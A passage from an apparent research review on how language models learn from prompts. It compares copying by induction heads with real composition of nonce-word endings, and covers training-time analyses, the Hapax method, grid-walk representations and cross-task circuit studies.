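| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 33% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 86% |
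| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 4% |

The models that copy score far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the prompt leads them to a particular wrong answer. The table also shows that OLMo-2-7B usually prefers the correct form to the copied one but writes it in full less than a third of the time, so preference and generation need separate measures.

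Pythia-12B mostly copies and Qwen3-1.7B mostly composes, so size does not explain the split. Size does matter within a family, as P(copy) is 0.86, 0.49, 0.10 and 0.02 for the four Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest. The amount of training may explain part of the difference between families, because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and newer models on trillions. But OLMoE-1B-7B, which Yang and colleagues followed separately, was still more likely to copy than to compose after 5 trillion.

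The copying models do use the query. The team replaced the activation at the requested value with the one from a prompt that requested the other value, such as "one" instead of "many". Three Pythia models then wrote the right form for the new request 59–69% of the time if the prompt had already shown that combination, but at most 8% of the time if it was the missing combination. For the composing models, the rate on the missing combination ranged from 26% in OLMo-2-7B to 91% in Qwen3-8B.

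Induction heads account for some of the copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the team took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores and replaced their outputs with those from other prompts. Given the correct start of the word, the model then chose the correct ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. But the share of missing forms it wrote in full rose only from 5% to 11%. Copying had masked some of the model's ability to choose the right ending, but reducing it did not enable the model to write whole forms reliably.

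Which demonstration counts as "closest" is also partly a convention. "Small many vok" shares a word with the query too, and copying its endings would give "wug-il-nak". In a version of the task with real Southern Quechua nouns, models did not consistently prefer either of the two combinations shown in the demonstrations. They seem to favour endings that have already appeared together, whichever demonstration they come from.

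### The order of events in training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B released many intermediate versions of the model, so Yang and colleagues could see when each ability appeared. All but one of these dates come from curves fitted to the results:

| Event | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the new nonce word (over 85% of prompts) | 11 |
| Gives the right ending for the first attribute alone (70%) | 76 |
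| Writes combinations that the prompt has shown (50%) | 224 |
| Gives the right ending for the second attribute alone (70%) | 338 |
| Requested value gains more influence than closest ending (D turns negative) | 336–630 |
| Four-choice accuracy on the missing combination passes 25% | 1,464 |
| Writes the missing combination (15%) | 3,586 |

So for hundreds of billions of tokens, the model relied more on the relevant word in the query while its accuracy stayed below chance, a change that accuracy alone would not have shown. On a new set of prompts, D turned negative in the same interval, and accuracy passed chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

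In the last row, at 3.9 trillion tokens (the end of the main training stage), the model still wrote the missing form only 17% of the time. P(copy) fell below 0.5 at the first tested version with a negative D, so the model's preference between the two main answers changed at about the same time as the influence. Accuracy probably improved later because "wug-or-nak" also has to beat the other two candidates.

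The delay also does not appear in every version of the task. When Yang and colleagues replaced the words and endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, and the requested value first had more influence at 168 billion. The long delay may therefore have more to do with building words from endings than with combining definitions in general.

Seven of the 17 training runs examined ended with accuracy above chance. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma-v0.1-1T met every criterion for the proposed order. An older run, OLMo-7B-0424, did not, because D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, after accuracy had passed chance. In the ten runs that stayed below chance, D never became permanently negative. A shift of influence to the query seems to accompany success, but only a few runs provide evidence that the shift comes first.

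### Which extra training changes the behaviour

Yang and colleagues then trained an intermediate version of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that mostly copied, on another billion tokens:

| Extra training text | P(copy) | Writes the missing form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary text, partly replaced by real passages that define a term and use it later | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary text, with 3% replaced by synthetic documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |

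The synthetic documents define endings and then ask for combinations, just as the test does, but with different nonce words, endings and templates. It isn't surprising that practice in the test's own format helps. But experiments with a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, show that it can learn to build missing combinations without practising them. Training on documents that asked for missing combinations raised exact generation from zero to 71% and 84% in two runs. Training on documents that asked only for combinations already shown in the same document with a different nonce word worked about as well, raising it to 65% and 77%.

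To discourage copying in the same small model, the team took ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer and penalised them for attending to the closest ending. Their attention to it fell from about a third to less than 1%, but P(copy) stayed at about 0.56 and the model never wrote the missing form.

The benefits of the synthetic documents did not extend far, although in the smaller model they carried over to the versions with codes and Quechua nouns. The team also trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, for five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. All five then wrote the missing form at least 91% of the time, but none improved overall on other tests of composition. OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 percentage points on SCAN, which requires translating commands into sequences of actions.

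A different kind of practice had almost the opposite result. Another language model rewrote real documents as short exercises, each defining a label, term or rule and asking a question that depended on the definition. Compared with training on the original documents, training on 57 million tokens of these exercises improved SmolLM2-1.7B's classification with nonce labels by 17.6 points on questions sorted by type, 17.2 on encyclopedia entries and 3.7 on questions from Yahoo. Accuracy with exchanged labels also rose. However, P(copy) did not change on the task with endings, and scores on some tests of reasoning about relations fell slightly. For this model, following a new label and combining two endings were separate skills, although both depend on definitions in the prompt.

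When the team trained Pythia-1.4B on the task itself, events did not follow the order seen in pretraining either. The model's accuracy passed chance within 20 steps, at about the same time as D turned negative.

### Training without a reward for copying

The models in these experiments had already learned to copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, asked what happens when training does little to encourage copying. They call their method Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

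Training normally adjusts the weights to improve the prediction of every token. Hapax leaves out any token x_j that completes a pair already present in the same stretch of text:

leave out x_j if (x_(j−1), x_j) = (x_(i−1), x_i) for some earlier i

If "Harry Potter" occurs twice, for example, and each name is one token, the model is not trained to predict the second "Potter". It can still use that token to predict later ones. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens as prediction targets.

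The team trained two models with a billion weights each on the same 40 billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax. On random sequences repeated twice, the standard test for induction, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower in relative terms. The team then gave both models five demonstrations of each of 34 tasks where the answer is not part of the query, such as naming capitals or translating words. The Hapax model did better on 13 of the 21 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference.

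That count includes four translation tasks, all in favour of Hapax. Among the remaining tasks, the result was nine to eight, with large differences in both directions:

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 38.5% | 68.6% |
| Present-Past | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Country-Capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| News topic | 34.5% | 7.4% |
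| Person-Instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The three tasks on which Hapax did much worse have only a few possible labels, so the correct one often appears in a demonstration. The same is true of the prompts with "zorp" and "wug". Hapax is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to form past tenses from examples without strong copying, but not that it can learn to use nonce labels that way.

Şahin and colleagues also ran the tasks with demonstrations that never contained the correct answer, and the Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on 20 of the 21 tasks where the difference was significant. They conclude that the ordinary model had partly succeeded by copying answers. But this test also puts a copying model at a disadvantage, because in a sentiment prompt without the correct label, every demonstration has the opposite label, much like Liu's prompts in which every animal was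 a "cat".

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026), a revised paper by the same team, reports similar counts. Hapax was ahead on 13 of 22 significant tasks in the ordinary test and on 26 of 28 when the demonstrations excluded the answer. Removing the answer changed the ordinary model's accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points and the Hapax model's by 0.8. A stricter variant, which also left out near-repetitions and so excluded 52.5% of the tokens, was ahead on only 7 of 24 tasks in the ordinary test. The stricter rule also removes useful training unrelated to copying.

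Hapax reduced the number of strong induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% during training, compared with one in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Function-vector heads still developed and still mattered for the tasks. The 2025 paper concludes that copying is not essential for learning this kind of task, while the revision makes the more cautious claim that the two are less closely linked in training than researchers had thought.

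### A grid of words

Copying can also produce what looks like an internal map. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, which is a long list of words where each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The model had to continue the walk, and its accuracy was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid. The words are real rather than nonce words, but their ordinary meanings are unrelated to their positions on the grid.

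After about 1,000 words, accuracy reached roughly 90%. The team also averaged the model's activations for each word in a late layer and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. To measure the resemblance, they used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j

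The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this lets it predict valid steps.

They considered copying as an alternative and rejected it. Their copying baseline answers perfectly once a word has appeared in the text. For n words and a context of length l, the probability of this is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, which is 64% for 25 words after 25 steps. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which fitted neither this baseline nor one that required two appearances. But the argument rules out only copying that is perfect from the first or second example. In Gao and Gao's experiments, Qwen gradually retrieved labels more reliably with repetition, and a similar improvement could explain Llama's slow start.

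Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the task needs no map. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbours, so an induction head that copies it always gives a valid answer. Removing heads from the model supports this:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
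| 4 strongest induction heads | about 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% |

Arditi proposes that previous-token heads, which perform the first step of induction, also create the grid in the plot. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. Arditi tested the idea by giving each word a random vector e_i and mixing once:

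new e_i = e_i + average of the neighbours' vectors

The random vectors showed no structure, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid because each now contained part of its neighbours. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost unrelated, so their cosine is about 0. After mixing, it is about 0.4 for two adjacent words in the middle of the grid and 0.1 for two diagonal ones. In Llama, removing the previous-token heads disrupted the grid in the plot, but removing the induction heads left it intact, so a clear grid does not guarantee good predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, likewise attributes the geometry mainly to neighbour mixing.

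The conference abstract of Arditi's post says that induction can "fully" explain performance, which goes further than the evidence. Without its 32 strongest induction heads, the model still did better than the accuracy of about 20% it would get by spreading all the probability evenly over the 16 words, and it kept improving as the walk got longer. Arditi also acknowledges that mixing should produce the grid early, whereas in Llama the grid becomes clear only after many words.

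Park and colleagues do not appear to have answered this argument directly, but their original paper contains a relevant experiment. They shifted the current word's activation along the plot's two main directions to another word's place on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. So these directions can influence the answer, though Park and colleagues describe the effect as partial. Copying might also explain the effect. If the shift makes the activation for "apple" resemble the one for "sand", later induction heads would copy the words that followed "sand".

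Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms are at work. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words and found both shapes in the activations, in separate directions. They also patched late-layer activations between a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended in the same word. This raised the probability of that word's neighbours on the source prompt's graph, even when the receiving prompt had never shown the word next to them. They take this as evidence that the model represents the whole graph. However, the source prompt was a long walk on that graph and had probably shown those pairs. Induction heads could already have retrieved the neighbours by a late layer, and the patch would then just carry them over.

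Models make little use of the map elsewhere. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The models continued a walk reliably when their answer followed it directly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The activations matched the grid equally well in both cases. Induction offers a simple explanation. In the second case, the last token before the answer is not a word from the grid, so a literal induction head has nothing to match.

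In a harder test, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with demonstrations of a rule such as "go two places down". Accuracy was about 40% at best. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75% on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

A random walk is an easy case for induction because any earlier successor is a valid answer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examines sequences in which a token's correct successor depends on the tokens before it. Some attention heads in Qwen2.5 models bring information about the preceding tokens to each position. Induction heads still copy an earlier successor, but they can use this information to choose which occurrence of the token to copy from.

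## What these tasks can and cannot show about in-context reasoning in general

An experiment may establish which attention heads a model uses to retrieve "quil" or to add a hidden 5. To conclude that the model reasons from context in this way generally, one also has to assume that:

- the model uses the same components for other tasks;
- it treats a new word in running text much as it treats a label in a list of pairs;
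- it answers correctly because it follows a procedure that works for any tokens;
- larger and newer models work in the same way.

### From one task to another

Comparisons of a few tasks give mixed evidence on whether models use the same attention heads for different in-context tasks. Models used separate sets of heads for off-by-one addition and for tasks such as antonyms, but for ABA patterns they relied largely on the heads that supply function vectors. Two studies from 2026 compared many more tasks.

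Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested ten tasks in five open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. Some tasks require calculation, such as "2 * 1 + 3", and others require knowledge of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". For each task, they wrote 500 pairs of prompts with different answers. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in answers, then kept the top 2.5% of connections as the task's circuit.

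They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. In a run on one prompt of a pair, they left the circuit's connections alone and replaced what passed along all the others with values from the paired prompt. If m measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, then

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m on the paired prompt) / (m on the normal prompt − m on the paired prompt).

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

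| Circuit taken from | Tested on arithmetic | Verb agreement | Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Spelling the numbers out made little difference, so the arithmetic circuit does not depend on digits. The parsing tasks, choosing which term to calculate first or which word heads a phrase, have similar structures, but their circuits transfer poorly to each other. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits.

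The separation is one-sided, however. The arithmetic circuit contributes nothing to verb agreement, but the verb-agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on arithmetic, 40% of what arithmetic's own circuit recovers. The circuit for parsing expressions does no better on arithmetic, although parsing seems to be part of calculating. A test with random connections would help show whether 0.24 reflects anything specific to these tasks. The team also warns that circuits with few connections in common may still depend on each other, because those few can matter a lot.

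Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the brain networks that people are thought to use. They examined neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, and scored each one on pairs of prompts with different answers:

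score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × (effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer)

Each task's list contained the top 0.1% of neurons for that task. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

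For lists of equal length, those overlaps mean that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Random lists would share about 0.1%. So even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons, but tasks in different domains share far more than chance. With the top 5% of neurons, the shares are about 25% within a domain and 19% across domains, so the domains are clearly separate only among the highest-scoring neurons.

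One of the language tasks is a version of the wug test. After "First, there were two utmesitions. Now there is one", the model must give the singular. The word is new, but the rule for English plurals is already in the weights, and the prompt doesn't demonstrate it. Han and colleagues reasonably class the task as language, and its results don't apply to prompts whose examples pair "zorp" with complaints.

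Neither study isolates pairing or aggregation. Kisako and colleagues' tasks have no demonstrations. Some of Han and colleagues' tasks include two labelled examples, but both prompts in a pair contain the same examples, so a neuron that only processes the examples scores near zero. Their method also leaves out attention heads, which move information from the demonstrations to the answer. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a circuit for arithmetic also handles grammar, though a model might use the same heads to read demonstrations of both.

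### From label pairs to words in use

In the four-line prompt, "zorp" is only a label, whereas an ordinary new word has a meaning that combines with the rest of the sentence. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can combine meanings this way, using sentences in which one word decides what a pronoun refers to. If city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators.

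The team replaced the deciding word with an invented one, such as "plested", and supplied a definition. They then put each of the two possible nouns in place of the pronoun and checked which one made the rest of the text more probable. These are the scores of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and five demonstrations, on sentences from the original Winograd test:

| Deciding word | Accuracy |
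|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 95.6% |
| Invented word with a synonym | 88.4% |
| Invented word with a definition | 78.6% |
| Existing word with a new definition | 75.6% |
| Invented word with no explanation | 52.0% |

Ten volunteers scored 91.7% on invented words with definitions. The 52.0% score is a useful control because it shows that the rest of the sentence does not reveal the answer.

PaLM could have solved the task by inferring that "plest" means "fear" and substituting the familiar word. To test this, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote twenty more items with definitions that have no one-word English equivalent, such as "to wear something for the first time" (Spanish "estrenar"). PaLM scored 76.0% on these items, so substitution is unlikely to explain most of its success, although twenty items are too few for a precise comparison.

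*MAGNIFICo* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) tested how well eleven models turned requests into database queries when a word had a new meaning. A request might ask for the station with the "baseline latitude", where "baseline" means "lowest". The prompt explained the new meaning through a one-line description, five examples or a long dialogue. The team divided each model's accuracy on these requests by its accuracy on the same requests in ordinary words, so that a model would not score lower just for being bad at database queries.

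The larger models learned a word's new meaning roughly as well from a description as from five examples. Performance tended to fall when the word was a random string of letters or when its usual meaning conflicted with the new one. This agrees with the finding that familiar labels make demonstrations easier to follow. Models did much worse when a request contained two new meanings at once, so learning each word separately was not enough to use them together.

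These scores come from older models and don't measure what current models can do. The results do show that a test with nonce labels leaves out two parts of learning a word: getting its meaning from a description and combining it with other meanings.

#### Rules in artificial languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three psychology experiments in which people learn a small invented language from examples. They tested two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and o3-mini, the second of which was tuned for explicit reasoning.

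In one experiment, some of nine nonce nouns formed the plural with "-ka" and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to form plurals of six new nouns. The table shows how often each group of learners used "-ka":

| | 5 regular nouns, 4 exceptions | 3 regular nouns, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals with "-ka" in the examples | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
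| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Children came close to applying a rule when regular nouns were in the majority, but did not apply it otherwise. Adults and o3-mini stayed closer to the share of the regular ending, "-ka", in the examples. A model could match o3-mini's averages without a rule for regular plurals, by picking an ending at random in proportion to how often it had appeared. But individual runs of o3-mini tended to use "-ka" either consistently or rarely, which random picking on each trial would not produce.

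The models did worse at judging whether sentences such as "alt deech erd hift" were correct. After 24 correct examples, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, and in many runs it wrote that it accepted only exact matches. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones. In a third experiment, on sequences of letters, the models received feedback after each judgement. Both improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar, as people did.

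Feedback may explain part of this contrast. In the sentence experiment, the examples contained no errors, so the rule "only these 24 sentences are correct" was consistent with everything the models had seen, even though it generalises badly. Ma and Xu studied only the models' answers, so they could not determine whether a model had failed to detect the pattern or had detected it without using it.

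#### A test that nobody could pass

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Each noun always appeared with the same shape word, here "mundi", while the colour and texture words varied. Children who learn many such nouns come to expect a new noun to name things of one shape too.

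The models had to choose between two shape words for each noun. They got every trained noun right but only 51–52% of the new ones, and Cacioli concludes that they had learned the individual nouns but not the general principle that shape matters. The test cannot support that conclusion, because nothing in the prompt or the training text indicated which shape went with a new noun. Even a learner that fully understood the principle would have had to guess.

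A smaller experiment by Cacioli is more relevant to learning from a prompt. Putting a sentence about a new noun before the query raised the correct shape word from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28. The same word rose to 4.33 when the query asked about a different new noun, so the example had made its shape word more likely in general, with almost no extra effect for the noun it described. This may be because the model barely distinguished between the nouns. Training had never adjusted their embeddings, and the model's activations for them were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.999. Kim and Lee's constructed embeddings were designed to avoid this problem.

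### From correct answers to a general algorithm

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations of in-context learning. If a model only reproduces patterns memorised from its training text, it should fail on sequences of random tokens, because that text almost certainly does not contain them. If it instead runs a symbolic algorithm, which ignores the identity of the tokens, it should do equally well with all tokens.

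They wrote six tasks, four of which used random tokens, and tested ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and four Llama models. These are some of the results:

| Task with random tokens | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated ten-token sequence | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, with ten different tokens inserted each time | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Copy the first of four tokens | 77.8% | 87.8% |
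| Copy the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Copy the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Copy the fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Give the label for a token in the input | 99.4% | 100% |
| The same, with ten irrelevant tokens in the input | 66.9% | 71.8% |

Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights was nearly perfect at plain repetition, which rules out memorisation of whole sequences as the explanation. But a model that had learned "copy the second token" should not do much worse at it than at "copy the fourth". Pythia's 22.4% accuracy at copying the second token is no better than picking one of the four tokens at random.

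Accuracy also depended on which tokens were used. Niu and colleagues could not easily count how often each token occurred in training, so they used its index in the tokenizer's vocabulary as a rough guide, since common tokens usually have lower indices. In the larger Pythia models, the correlation between a token's index and accuracy on repetition was about −0.7. Frequency is probably not the only cause, because accuracy was higher with common whole words than with tokens from any index range, including the lowest.

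Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm. This is right if an algorithm has to work equally well for every token, but a model can follow one procedure throughout and still make more mistakes with rare tokens. Suppose an induction head gives the correct earlier position a score of L and 20 other positions a score of 0. Its attention on the correct position is

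e^L / (e^L + 20).

This is about 95% when L = 6 and about 50% when L = 3. If the model represents rare tokens less distinctly, their scores will be lower and the same head will copy them less reliably. The results therefore contradict the claim that induction works regardless of the tokens, but not the claim that induction heads do the copying.

The team also argues that scaling up will not remove these limits, because the gap between common and rare tokens stopped shrinking early in Pythia's training and was similar across model sizes. That evidence comes from one model family. Llama-3.2-3B, which has about a quarter of Pythia-12B's weights, scored 93.7% on the task with inserted tokens, so a different training run can at least reduce some of the limits.

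High accuracy on new cases doesn't show that a model has found the whole rule. Suppose an object's size and weight can each be low, medium or high, and the rule is to answer "yes" only when both are high. A model that has instead learned to answer "yes" whenever weight is high and size is medium or high would still be right on eight of the nine combinations.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four models with 24 to 72 billion weights on 48 rules of this general kind. The researchers gave 100 or 200 labelled examples for each rule and checked that only one rule fit them. The models often predicted new cases accurately but could not state the rule in full. Their stated rules tended to include irrelevant attributes or allow too many levels. A model might use a rule that it cannot state, so these failures do not prove that its predictions came from a wrong rule. But testing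 only the predictions would not have revealed these failures.

### From small open models to the strongest ones

Tracing a circuit requires access to a model's activations, and most of the strongest current models are closed. Outside researchers can study such a model's answers but cannot patch its attention heads. The most detailed circuits come from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and mechanisms can change with size even within one family. For example, cutting the links between demonstrations hurt performance on the capital-cities task much less in the larger Gemma-2 models than in the smallest.

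Han and colleagues found a similar division among neurons in larger open models, with up to 123 billion weights, but they did not trace how those models learn from demonstrations. A closed model's behaviour can rule out some explanations, but it seldom identifies the mechanism. For example, if the model answers correctly on a prompt where copying would give the wrong answer, copying cannot explain that answer.

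Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A circuit at the final arrow explains how a model chooses one token, and it may operate repeatedly during a long solution. But the model can also write down a rule and reread it later, which the short prompts in these experiments do not allow. These tasks test mechanisms, not the limits of AI mathematics.

### Whether meaningless prompts are too unnatural

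A more general objection is that a model may process meaningless labels in a way it seldom uses elsewhere, because people rarely write lists that pair sentences with "zorp" and "wug". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* that mechanisms found in simple or synthesised tasks may not generalise to broader contexts.

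Some evidence supports the objection. Gao and Gao had to add many attention heads to their account when the labels were ordinary words. In Qwen, the lookup switches on mainly when labels repeat, which happens in a list of demonstrations but often not in ordinary text.

Researchers who use these tasks can reply that only controlled prompts let them make matched causal comparisons, such as swapping "quil" and "zorp" while leaving every other token unchanged.

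Matched, causal comparisons are also possible with prompts whose words keep their ordinary meanings. Xu and colleagues gave models descriptions paired with words, then a query such as "Earth's natural satellite", whose answer is "moon". They changed the demonstrations' descriptions, their words or the query one at a time, then restored part of the residual stream from the original prompt. In Llama-3.1 70B and other models, they found a subspace in the middle and late layers that affects the answer.

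This task cannot replace nonce labels, however, because it shows how a model finds a word it already knows rather than how it learns a new pairing. Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 74.6% with one demonstration to 88.0% with 24, but no demonstration included the fact being queried, such as that the Earth's satellite is the moon.

The objection therefore limits claims about how widely a model uses a mechanism, but does not cast doubt on whether the mechanism exists. The best response is to run meaningful and meaningless versions of a task in the same model and compare the components it uses, as Gao and Gao did with labels. Their comparison suggests that a circuit found with nonce labels may be only part of the natural mechanism.

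### Checking an imagined claim

Suppose a team has found twenty reader heads that retrieve nonce labels in an open model. The team claims that the model uses the same heads to learn any new word from a definition. To test this, it writes short texts that define "plest" as either "fear" or "support" and then ask who plested violence. The claim would need at least these controls:

| Control | Result that would support the claim |
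|---|---|
| Ask people the same questions | They nearly always agree on the answer, so the text determines it |
| Leave out the definition | Accuracy falls to about 50% |
| Define a different invented word instead | Accuracy also falls to about 50% |
| Remove twenty random heads from the same layers | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Remove the readers, but write "feared" or "supported" instead of "plested" | Accuracy hardly changes |
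| Patch the readers from a text with the opposite definition | The answer changes |
| Patch them from a text with a reworded definition | The answer stays the same |

In a hypothetical test, accuracy is 90% with the definition and 50% without it, so the definition adds 40 points. Removing the reader heads lowers accuracy to 62%, a loss of 28 points or 70% of the gain, while removing random heads lowers it only to 88%. This looks like good evidence for the claim.

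Whether the readers matter mainly for the new word depends on the control with familiar words. If accuracy there falls only from 96% to 94%, they do. If it falls from 96% to 68%, the same 28-point loss as with the new word, the readers probably help to connect the verb with the right people whether or not the verb is new.

Qwen relies on repeated labels, but a definition may appear only once, so there is reason to doubt the claim even before it is tested. The team should test texts that use the new word once and texts that use it several times. It should also include both common and rare tokens, since either the readers or the rest of the model may handle rare ones less well.

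Success on all these tests would support a claim about verbs with short definitions in one model. A claim about "any new word" would also require tests with nouns and adjectives, definitions that have to be inferred from use, and longer documents. If removing the reader heads changed nothing, they might still normally contribute, because backup heads could have replaced them. Patching in the reader heads' activations from a text with the opposite definition would be a better test, since the heads would stay active but carry the wrong information.
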